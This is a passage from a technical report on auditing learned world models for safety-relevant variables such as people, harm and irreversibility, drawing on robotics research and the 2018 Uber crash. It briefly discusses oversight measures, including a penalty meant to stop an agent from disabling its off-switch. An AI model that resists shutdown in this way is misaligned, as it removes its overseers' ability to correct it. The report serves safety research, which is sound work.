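# Auditing learned world models for safety-relevant variables

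## World models, planners and the question an audit asks

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change under given actions. A system with a world model can compare courses of action by their predicted results before it carries out any of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds. It also reports that researchers in robotics, video generation and game-playing now all use the term but don't agree on what a world model should predict or how to build one. The world models that matter most for safety are those whose predictions are used to choose actions.

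A delivery robot has to carry a parcel to the door at the end of an office corridor where a person is standing. The door's position is a goal-relevant variable, a quantity that affects how well the system achieves its goal. The person's position is a safety-relevant variable, a quantity that bears on whether an action is acceptable. One quantity is often both, since knocking someone down usually delays the parcel. But suppose the person is leaning against the wall with one foot stuck out, and the quickest route to the door crosses that foot. The parcel arrives on time whether or not the robot avoids the foot, so safety is the only reason to track it. An audit tests whether the model represents the foot's position and whether that representation affects the robot's route.

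### Once round the loop

The robot's camera and wheel sensors produce an observation. An encoder turns the observation, usually together with recent ones, into a latent state: a list of numbers that summarises the present situation. The predictive part of the model takes this latent state and a candidate action, say half a metre forward, and computes the latent state to expect a moment later. Feeding that result back in with a second action gives the state after that, and so on. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout. A planner generates many candidate action sequences, scores the rollout of each against the goal, and picks the best. The robot then carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and starts again. In symbols, with $o$ for observations, $z$ for latent states and $a$ for actions:

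$$z_t = E(o_{\le t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_{a} \text{score}(\hat z_{t+1}, \dots, \hat z_{t+T})$$

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta that runs this whole loop on robot arms. Its encoder turns each 256 by 256 pixel camera frame into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, about 360,000 numbers in all. A predictor with about 300 million parameters learned from under 62 hours of robot video how those numbers change when the arm moves. The user gives the goal as a photograph of the desired result, which the same encoder processes. A plan's score is the summed absolute difference between the final predicted state and the encoded photograph. The planner samples action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest scores, samples again around them, and repeats this several times. In reaching tests, the arm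 came within 4 cm of its target in laboratories that did not appear in the training data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a current system that plans the same way with a predictor of billions of parameters.

Some systems use the world model only during training. In DreamerV3, the system presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), a separate network called the actor practises on the world model's rollouts. The trained actor then chooses actions directly, without looking ahead. Gaps in the model can still cause harm, because a robot that has practised only in imagined corridors without feet will drive through real ones as if no feet were there. Other agents have no separate world model to inspect, although *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a broad enough range of goals must have learned one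 implicitly.

### Three things to train on

The training objective, rather than a human designer, determines what the latent state contains. The well-known systems fall into three groups.

DreamerV3 reconstructs observations. A decoder has to rebuild the camera image from the latent state, which pushes the encoder to keep whatever the image contains. (It is not a pure case, because the model also learns to predict rewards and whether the episode continues.)

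V-JEPA 2 predicts latent states. Its encoder first learns from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of masked parts of a clip rather than their pixels. Assran and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the predictor to match the encoding of the next frame. Neither stage uses a reward. They intend the encoder to drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and they note that the robot's abilities depend on what the encoder has captured.

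*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a game-playing program that predicts reward, value (the total reward to expect from a position onwards) and the move that a search would favour. Its latent state does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the board. The aim is value equivalence, which means that the model should give the same value calculations as the true environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions. This is enough for winning at Go, since MuZero matched a predecessor that had the rules built in. In a corridor, unlike on a Go board, things can go wrong that the score does not reflect.

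### Four questions, in the order of the loop

Low prediction error does not show that the model represents the foot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the system needs in order to choose safely. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, writes that developers do not typically design world models to represent safety constraints or operating limits explicitly.

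An auditor also can't tell from an accident alone what caused it. If the robot runs over the foot, the fault may lie in the camera, the encoder, the predictor or the planner, and each needs a different repair. Wang and colleagues divide the life of such a system into six stages. The first four cover observations, internal state, predicted dynamics, and evaluation with planning, and an audit can ask one question about each.

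*Is the variable in the observations?* If the parcel blocks the camera's view of the floor, no amount of training will let the model detect the foot. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated robot on a hot plate. In ordinary colour images, the robot looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A safety controller trained on those images stops on the plate, where the damage never shows. With an infrared camera added, the controller drives off before the robot overheats. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state the general proposition that if two situations produce the same observation, they produce the same latent state. A better encoder can recover information the first one dropped only if the sensors captured it.

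*Is the variable in the latent state?* A camera may show a foot clearly while the encoder produces nearly the same latent state with or without it. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to read one variable from the latent states of a frozen world model. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in a simulated world where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. As a reference, they first trained a network to estimate stiffness from the raw sensor data. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They then probed a world model that received the same data, including touch. The probe scored −0.01, so it recovered no stiffness information even though the input contained it. When they also trained the world model to predict future touch and finger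 motion, the probe scored 0.50.

An audit also asks whether the model's forecasts depend on the variable that a probe finds. A probe may locate a foot precisely even though the predictor produces the same rollout with or without the foot. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes between information that one can decode and a state that one can manipulate to change the model's later predictions. In one of Tan and colleagues' models, for example, a probe read drag almost perfectly, yet the model forecast that objects with more drag would glide further, which is backwards.

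Training data can hide this kind of fault. *Do-JEPA* (2026) explains that a planner has to compare what would happen if the robot took different actions, but the model has learned only what happened next in the logs. Suppose human operators recorded the corridor data and always braked near people. A model can then fit every log and still have no basis for predicting what would happen if the robot passed a person at full speed, because no operator tried it.

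*Does the planner's choice respond to it?* Even a perfect forecast has no effect on the choice if the score leaves it out. V-JEPA 2's score compares only the last predicted state with the goal photograph. In the corridor, a rollout that correctly predicts the wheel going over the person's foot would score as well as one that keeps well clear of the person, as long as both end squarely in front of the door. Wang and colleagues propose a test for this stage, the decision-critical error, which compares a reference model with an altered one. Both models start from the same situation and the same candidate plans. For each model, the auditor lists the safety-relevant facts about those plans, such as which are feasible, which is safest and which one the planner selects. The error is 1 if the two lists differ anywhere and 0 if they agree.

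An auditor could delete the person from the latent state and see whether the robot still follows the same path. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) run a similar test on an agent without a separate world model, in the survival game Crafter. They alter one thing in a game state, hold the rest fixed, and record how the agent's estimate of its future reward changes.

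The order matters because some answers are more conclusive than others. If the sensors never register the foot, the model can hardly do well on the later tests, except by guessing from clues such as the time of day. A failed probe is less conclusive. Tan and colleagues also found that a linear probe read drag only weakly from the latent states, even though the forecasts shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. A good result at one stage does not guarantee a good result at the next.

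### Three senses of value neutrality

So far, this report has treated the world model as a possible source of accidents. Some researchers also hope to make it a component that does not work toward any goal, for two practical reasons.

A world model can be reused for different tasks. The same V-JEPA 2 model can plan for a new task when given a new photograph. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), likewise learns its world model from video and actions before it acquires its rewards and policy. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the idea to AI alignment. It proposes finding the search process inside a trained system and aiming it at a different target.

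The other reason is inspection. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that fully understanding an AI's world model is more realistic than fully understanding its goals and thoughts as well, and may be enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach with three separate parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that works out how confident we can be that the AI system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The verifier's result is only as trustworthy as the world model, so people should be able to audit that model.

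The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* relays the argument that machine learning tends to favour systems that learn a policy straight from reward, because they need much less compute to run than systems with a separate world model. They also transfer badly, because a policy that is optimal under one reward may do very poorly under another. Developers therefore have to choose to build a separate world model and accept the extra compute.

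Value neutrality is the claim that such a component favours no particular goal. The claim can mean three different things, and a model may satisfy one of them and fail the others. (Whether an audit could ever establish any of them is a harder matter.)

Neutrality of coverage means that the model keeps variables the current goal does not need, like the foot by the wall. This neutrality can only be partial, because the model is, by the Shanghai team's definition, a compression of the world under limited computing power, and any such compression leaves something out. A claim of neutral coverage therefore needs to list the goals or variables the model is meant to cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly makes the adequate level of detail depend on the safety specification and the context of use.

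Forecasts are neutral when nothing biases them towards outcomes the goal favours. A model is not neutral if it overpredicts how often people will step aside because that prediction got parcels delivered during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Even a classifier that artificially gives one class double weight has a preference in this sense. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to rule out such preferences by making training updates depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, never on what happens after someone acts on a prediction. The model can still make errors that don't come from a preference, and a planner can turn these into a bias. If it picks the best of a thousand rollouts, it will tend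 to pick one in which the model's errors happened to make the outcome look better.

A model's categories are neutral when they presuppose no value judgement. A map of the corridor that marks each patch of floor as free or blocked puts a person and a cardboard box in the same class, which is enough for a robot that only needs to avoid getting stuck. A category of "harm" would separate them, but someone would have to decide whether brushing against a person's sleeve counts as harm, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that harm is not easy to formalise.

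Neutrality in this sense can conflict with coverage. A direct way to make a world model keep safety-relevant variables is to train it on examples labelled safe or unsafe, and every label records somebody's judgement. Mootz and colleagues compared this design with two others in a simulated navigation task: a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, and a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, beside an unchanged world model. When all three were calibrated to the same risk of accepting an unsafe action, the system with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals, so keeping the judgements out of the world model did not reduce performance in that task.

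## Turning people, harm and irreversibility into labels that can be tested

Before an auditor can use a probe to test whether a latent state contains a person, someone has to label each recorded frame with the value the probe should predict, such as whether a person is there, where they are standing, or how badly the robot would hurt them. If the label stands for something slightly different from what the auditor cares about, even a perfect probe score means little. People, harm and irreversibility each have several candidate labels, and every candidate gets some cases wrong.

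### People

The simplest label is 1 if a person is in the scene and 0 if not. It is easy to produce and is enough for a robot that stops whenever anyone is near. But in the corridor, the label is 1 whether the person's foot is in the robot's way or tucked against the wall. A position label can distinguish those cases if it covers the whole body. If it records only a single point at the hips, it places the leaning person safely by the wall even when their foot is in the robot's way.

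Likely movement is harder to label because it is a probability distribution over where the person will be in a few seconds, and a log contains only the one path the person took. The person may also have taken that path because of what the robot did. Vulnerability is how badly a given impact would injure the person, or how well they could get out of the way.

A fatal crash shows how far these labels can diverge. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car used an engineered perception and prediction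 system, not a learned world model. Because the system's categories were explicit, we can trace exactly how the category it assigned to the woman changed the path it predicted for her.

The software sorted each detected object into one of four categories: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or other. It usually assigned the object a goal based on its category, then predicted its path from that goal and its past positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded its past positions.

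| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
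| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on its path |

After most changes of category, the software treated the woman as a stationary object. When a category lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane with the traffic rather than cross. Even the right category might not have been enough, since the design gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal. The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only while the category stayed the same.

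This system could have passed an audit of position alone, because it tracked her from 5.6 seconds before the crash until impact. It would have failed on the presence of a person and on likely movement. Blood tests after her death found methamphetamine, and the NTSB thought drug use had possibly impaired her perception and judgement, a kind of vulnerability that lidar could not have detected. An auditor who wants to label such vulnerability has to use information from outside the sensor data or settle for a cruder label, such as "on foot".

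The categories were only part of what went wrong. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

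### Harm

The obvious label for harm is a bad outcome, such as a broken foot or a dead patient. It doesn't separate what the system did from what would have happened anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start instead from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They turn this into a quantity:

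$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the circumstances and $y$ the outcome. $\bar a$ is the default action with which $a$ is compared, and $y^*$ is an outcome that the default might have produced for the same person. $U$ measures how well off the person is. Taking the maximum with zero excludes cases in which the default would have been no better.

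Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Of 100 patients, 50 would recover untreated. Treatment 1 saves 30 of the other 50, leaving 80 survivors. The 20 who die would have died anyway, so the expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 also leaves 80 survivors, but if the allergy is equally common in both groups of 50, 10 of the 20 who die would have lived without treatment. The expected harm is then 0.1 per patient, counting a death as a loss of 1.

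Compared with no treatment, both treatments save a net 30 lives. Treatment 1 saves 30 people and kills nobody who would have lived, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. A system that uses only survival rates cannot distinguish between them.

The 0.1 also depends on the assumption about the allergy. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, the harm would be 0, and if it affected only those who would have recovered, the harm would be 0.2. Survival rates would be the same in all three cases, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated to find out which case holds. A harm label therefore needs a causal model as well as a log. In a simulator, an auditor can rerun the same episode with a different action, but for real-world data the label is an estimate with its own errors.

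A harm label also needs a default action. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, Bob is worse off than if he had received them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this by taking "no gift" as the default, which makes the harm zero. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them is a harm. The formula doesn't supply the default, so whoever writes the label has to choose it.

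Preemption is a more serious difficulty. Alice robs Bob of his clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so the simple comparison shows no harm from what Alice did. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about Alice's direct effect on Bob, which they compute by imagining that Alice does not rob him while holding fixed the fact that Eve did not. Bob keeps his clubs in that scenario, so Alice's robbery counts as harm.

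Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this leaves the modeller free to choose which causal paths to count. Their own definition requires that the person end up below a default level of wellbeing, and that the action be an actual cause of their ending up there rather than somewhere better. The test for an actual cause allows any other facts to be held at their real values, so Alice's action counts as harm without the modeller having to choose a path. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition counts too much as harm. Suppose an officer sees a soldier drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have worked. By this definition,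 the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer chose could have saved him.

There is a further pair of cases that I think no formula on the causal model alone can settle.

Richens and colleagues describe two stories that have the same causal model with different names on the variables. In the first, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, but many would say that she did not harm him in the second.

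The list of available actions matters too. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car ahead. The swerve injures its passenger, but hitting the other car would have injured him worse. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the self-driving car harmed him but prevented something worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he would have steered clear, preventing the worse injury no longer justifies the harm. They quote the philosopher Bradley, who calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions. An auditor doesn't need a final theory of harm, but should record the default action, the measure of wellbeing and the alternatives considered for each harm label. Otherwise two annotators can label the same frame differently without either having made a mistake.

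### Irreversibility

An action is irreversible if the earlier state can't be regained afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make this exact by defining how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that a policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$, $R$ is the probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$ under the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 10 steps away scores 0.90 and one 100 steps away scores 0.37, so $R$ also reflects how long the return takes. The simplest irreversibility label is $1 - R$, computed from the present state back to the earlier one.

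Taken literally, this label marks almost everything as irreversible, since time passes and people eat food whatever the robot does. Penalising a system for such changes can also make it interfere to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, agents penalised for losing options that the starting state had offered took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. It is better to compare the result of an action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, which is the problem of the default action again. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so spilling the coffee while driving safely would not count as a change.

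The simple label also ignores scale, because it gives the maximum score of 1 to breaking one vase and to breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' remedy, averages the loss of reachability over all states, comparing the present state $s$ with a baseline $s'$:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

In a grid world where an agent had to push a box out of its way, the simple measure gave every push the same score, and the agent jammed the box into a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

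The measure still responds oddly to scale. Suppose a state records only which vases are intact, and $\gamma = 1$. Breaking one vase rules out half of all combinations and scores 0.5. Breaking two scores 0.75, and breaking a hundred scores almost 1, which is just under twice the score for breaking one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities instead of lost states. They take a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which stand for other goals the agent might have had, and add up how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each one, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

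$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward under $R_i$ that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally for $R_i$. With one reward function for each vase, a hundred broken vases score a hundred times as much as one. Five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect in the box-pushing world, so the functions don't have to be this specific.

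This penalty, known as attainable utility preservation, counts gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues included gains so that an agent would also be penalised for disabling its off-switch, which lets it achieve more. The penalty is an awkward label for irreversibility, because a robot that repairs a lift may score as high as one that breaks it.

Both measures concern what the agent can still do, and they capture little about who bears the burden of returning to the earlier state. If the robot breaks someone's toe and the toe heals, then with $\gamma = 1$ waiting restores the earlier state and the injury counts as reversible. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers the time a return takes but not its other burdens. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) include cost when they classify software agents' actions in *Revisable by Design*. Reading a file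 changes nothing, and deleting a newly created file undoes its creation exactly. They call sending an email or booking a ticket compensable, because a sent email can only be followed by a correction and cancelling a ticket may incur a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation is prohibitively costly, and someone has to decide where that threshold lies.

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states. This is feasible in a grid world but not with camera images, where a system has to learn an estimate. The distance between latent states that many planners already use can't serve as that estimate because it is symmetric. V-JEPA 2's score, for example, is the same in both directions.

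Suppose a robot at the top of a loading-bay step, in state $z$, can roll off in one move and land in state $z'$, from which it can't climb back. A distance $d$ that counts moves should make $d(z,z')$ at most 1 and $d(z',z)$ enormous. If $d$ is symmetric, both are at most 1. If it also obeys the triangle inequality, so that going via a third point is never shorter than going direct, then for any goal $g$:

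$$d(z',g) \le d(z',z) + d(z,g) \le 1 + d(z,g)$$

By this measure, falling off the step costs the robot at most one extra move, even though it will never reach the goal.

Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, make this argument for an agent that falls through thin ice, and train an asymmetric distance to replace the symmetric one. Training pushes randomly chosen pairs of frames apart while keeping consecutive frames at most one step apart. The recordings contain falls but no recoveries, so no constraint limits the distance from the bottom back to the top, and it grows. The method needs no failure labels, but as a source of labels it can't distinguish an impossible return from one that nobody recorded. For example, if no operator ever reversed out of a particular parking bay, the method may treat the bay as impossible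 to leave.

### Proxies and thresholds

No sensor measures harm or irreversibility directly. In practice an auditor picks a measurable quantity that usually goes with them, such as impact speed for injury or temperature for burns, and often a threshold that turns it into a yes or no. (The labels in the wax and rice experiments described later are proxies of this kind.)

The Tempe car shows that a threshold can ignore differences in how severe a collision would be. Its software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was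 not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact.

That design treats all unavoidable collisions alike, although a pedestrian's chances of survival depend heavily on speed. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber had not switched it off during automated driving. In the simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The limits also described the car's braking, which is only loosely connected to what happens to a person in front of the car.

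If an audit's label is "collision, yes or no", a model can pass without representing the difference between a bruise and a death. A graded label also shows trade-offs that are lost when a threshold is applied. When Richens and colleagues applied their measure of harm to a dose-response model for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. A label of "patient improved" would hardly have distinguished the two doses. Storing the raw quantity, such as speed, force or distance, and applying thresholds afterwards is therefore safer, because others can then see and change the thresholds.

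Even with graded labels, someone has to decide what to label. Volvo's braking system could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, so it covered moose but not cats. There may be good reasons for that (hitting a moose can kill the people in the car), but they depend on a judgment about what matters. Uber's designers made a similar choice when they omitted mid-block crossing from the goals a pedestrian could have.

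Even random reward functions depend on a choice about what matters, because they are functions of the state and someone decides what the state records. If it has no entry for a person's injury, no reward function can depend on one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback, which makes the judgement explicit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of an attainable-utility penalty while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. Philosophers disagree about whether any category can be free of such judgements, but an auditor can at least publish the list of categories used, say who chose them and name what the list leaves out.

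## How the training objective decides which variables are kept

Training pushes an encoder to keep a variable only if discarding it would raise the loss. Under several common losses, a model can discard the foot in the corridor without any such increase. An auditor with a good label for the foot may therefore find nothing in the latent state that matches it, even if training went as planned.

### Models that agree about every delivery

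The most exact account of what a model may leave out concerns systems like MuZero, which plan by comparing values. Such systems can calculate values by repeating one step, the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the update is:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Repeating the update from any starting $v$ converges on the true value of the policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if its own update $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ always gives the same result:

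$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal V$$

A smaller version of the corridor has three positions: start, middle and door. The person with the outstretched foot is either present in the middle or absent, which makes six states. At each step the robot drives forward one position or waits. If the person is present, they have a 20% chance of leaving at each step, and nobody new arrives. The foot doesn't slow the robot down. The only reward is 1 for reaching the door, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Always driving is worth 1 from the middle and 0.9 from the start, whether or not the person is there.

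Suppose a model merges "person present" and "person absent". Applying the update for driving to these values gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ at the start and $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ in the middle. The environment gives the same numbers in all cases, so the merged model is value equivalent even though it does not represent whether a person is present.

We can add one function to $\mathcal V$ that equals −10 when the robot and the person are both in the middle, and 0 otherwise. At the start, the true update for driving is then $0.9 \times (0.8 \times -10) = -7.2$ if the person is present and 0 if not. The merged model has only one starting state, so it can't produce both numbers. To agree with the environment, a model now has to separate the two cases and assign the correct 80% probability to the person staying.

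Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models. With enough of them, only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates. In a finite world, it is enough to have as many linearly independent policies as actions and as many linearly independent functions as states. The corridor needs two policies and six functions, but functions that depend only on the robot's position can supply at most three.

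Grimm and colleagues see the freedom to omit detail as an advantage. When they limited model capacity, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models fitted to predict every transition, because the value-equivalent models used no capacity on detail that planning didn't need.

### Which policies count

A delivery reward doesn't supply the function that scores −10. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a second paper by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), covers the case where $\mathcal V$ contains only real value functions, each one the value of some policy under the system's own reward. More than one model can then remain in the equivalent set, even with every policy included. Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy under consideration depends on $x$ alone. A model may then give $y$ any dynamics. If it still values every policy correctly, its best policy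 is also the best in the real environment, as measured by the reward. The paper's example of $y$ is the background of an image. The foot is another example as long as every policy under consideration ignores it.

A model must represent the person to correctly value a more considerate policy, in which the robot waits at the start until the person has left, although the reward still counts only parcels. While the person is there, the value $w$ of this policy satisfies $w = 0.9\,(0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8\,w)$, which gives 0.58, compared with 0.9 when the corridor is empty. But a robot trained on deliveries learns that driving on is worth more, so it evaluates waiting less and less often. Grimm and colleagues show that under mild assumptions MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the error in this kind of equivalence. MuZero draws its action sequences from its own current policy, so what its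 model covers also depends on how accurate the model is for policies MuZero seldom follows.

### A person as an obstacle

Suppose the person now blocks the robot's path until they leave. Driving is worth 0.58 from the start if the person is there and 0.9 if not (the calculation is the same as for waiting), so even a model trained only on deliveries has to keep some information about them. But it doesn't have to keep the fact that they are a person. If a cardboard box were there instead, and a colleague cleared it away with a probability of 20% per step, driving would also be worth 0.58, so the model could use one latent state, "blocked", for both.

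Suppose the robot has a third action, pushing through, which shoves a person or a box aside equally fast. Pushing is worth 0.9 in both cases, so a planner with this model will push people. If people tend to step aside and boxes don't, the model has to distinguish them, but only by how soon they clear the way. An auditor who finds that a probe can separate people from boxes should therefore check whether the probe detects anything beyond this difference in timing.

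Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, recommend models that keep only the variables relevant to the reward. In their example, a squirrel has to reach a nut before a hawk catches it. The model keeps the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction, and drops the cloud, the wind and the weather. They prove that planning with such a model loses no value. It also takes less computation, since the computation for one step of a standard planning method grows with the square of the number of states, and dropping a single yes-or-no variable reduces it by three quarters. The hawk stays in the model because it can end the squirrel's run. A second squirrel that the first might knock over on its way could be dropped if knocking it over did not affect the reward.

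A trained model can keep more variables than these results require. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and gave it a latent state of only four numbers. They plotted the latent state for every combination of position and speed. The grid of positions and speeds was still largely recognisable, although no part of the loss required the model to preserve it. But training had warped the grid, and neighbouring combinations with very different values ended up far apart. Position and speed both affect the value, however, so the experiment can't show what happens to a variable that doesn't.

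De Vries and colleagues also found that rollouts drifted into a region of latent space that encoded observations did not occupy. A probe trained on encoded observations may therefore be inaccurate when applied to rollouts.

### Discarding variables on purpose

Some designers deliberately remove variables, for good engineering reasons. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer, a forerunner of DreamerV3, to make a simulated cheetah run in front of either a plain background or a video. With the plain background, a half-size model did almost as well as a double-size one. With the video, models of all sizes did much worse, but larger ones did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the background was using up the models' capacity. In some tests, Dreamer's reconstructions showed the background but missed the outline of the animal it was controlling.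 Training a model to reconstruct images therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep information about a small object like a foot.

Their remedy splits the latent state into two parts, which together have to rebuild the image. They train the first part to predict the reward, and they train the second against a reward predictor so that nothing in it helps to predict the reward. They then train the policy on rollouts of the first part alone. In the corridor, the foot would belong in the second part. A probe on the whole latent state could find it there, but the robot would still drive over it because the policy never receives that part.

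*CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the latent state by what the robot can control instead of by reward. One region responds to the robot's actions, and the other covers everything else. The planner can ignore the second region, which is where a person who moves independently of the robot is mostly represented.

### Predicting the next latent state

Taking the reward out of training removes the pull towards deliveries, but something still has to make the model keep the foot. A widely studied recipe for training without rewards comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, and has two terms:

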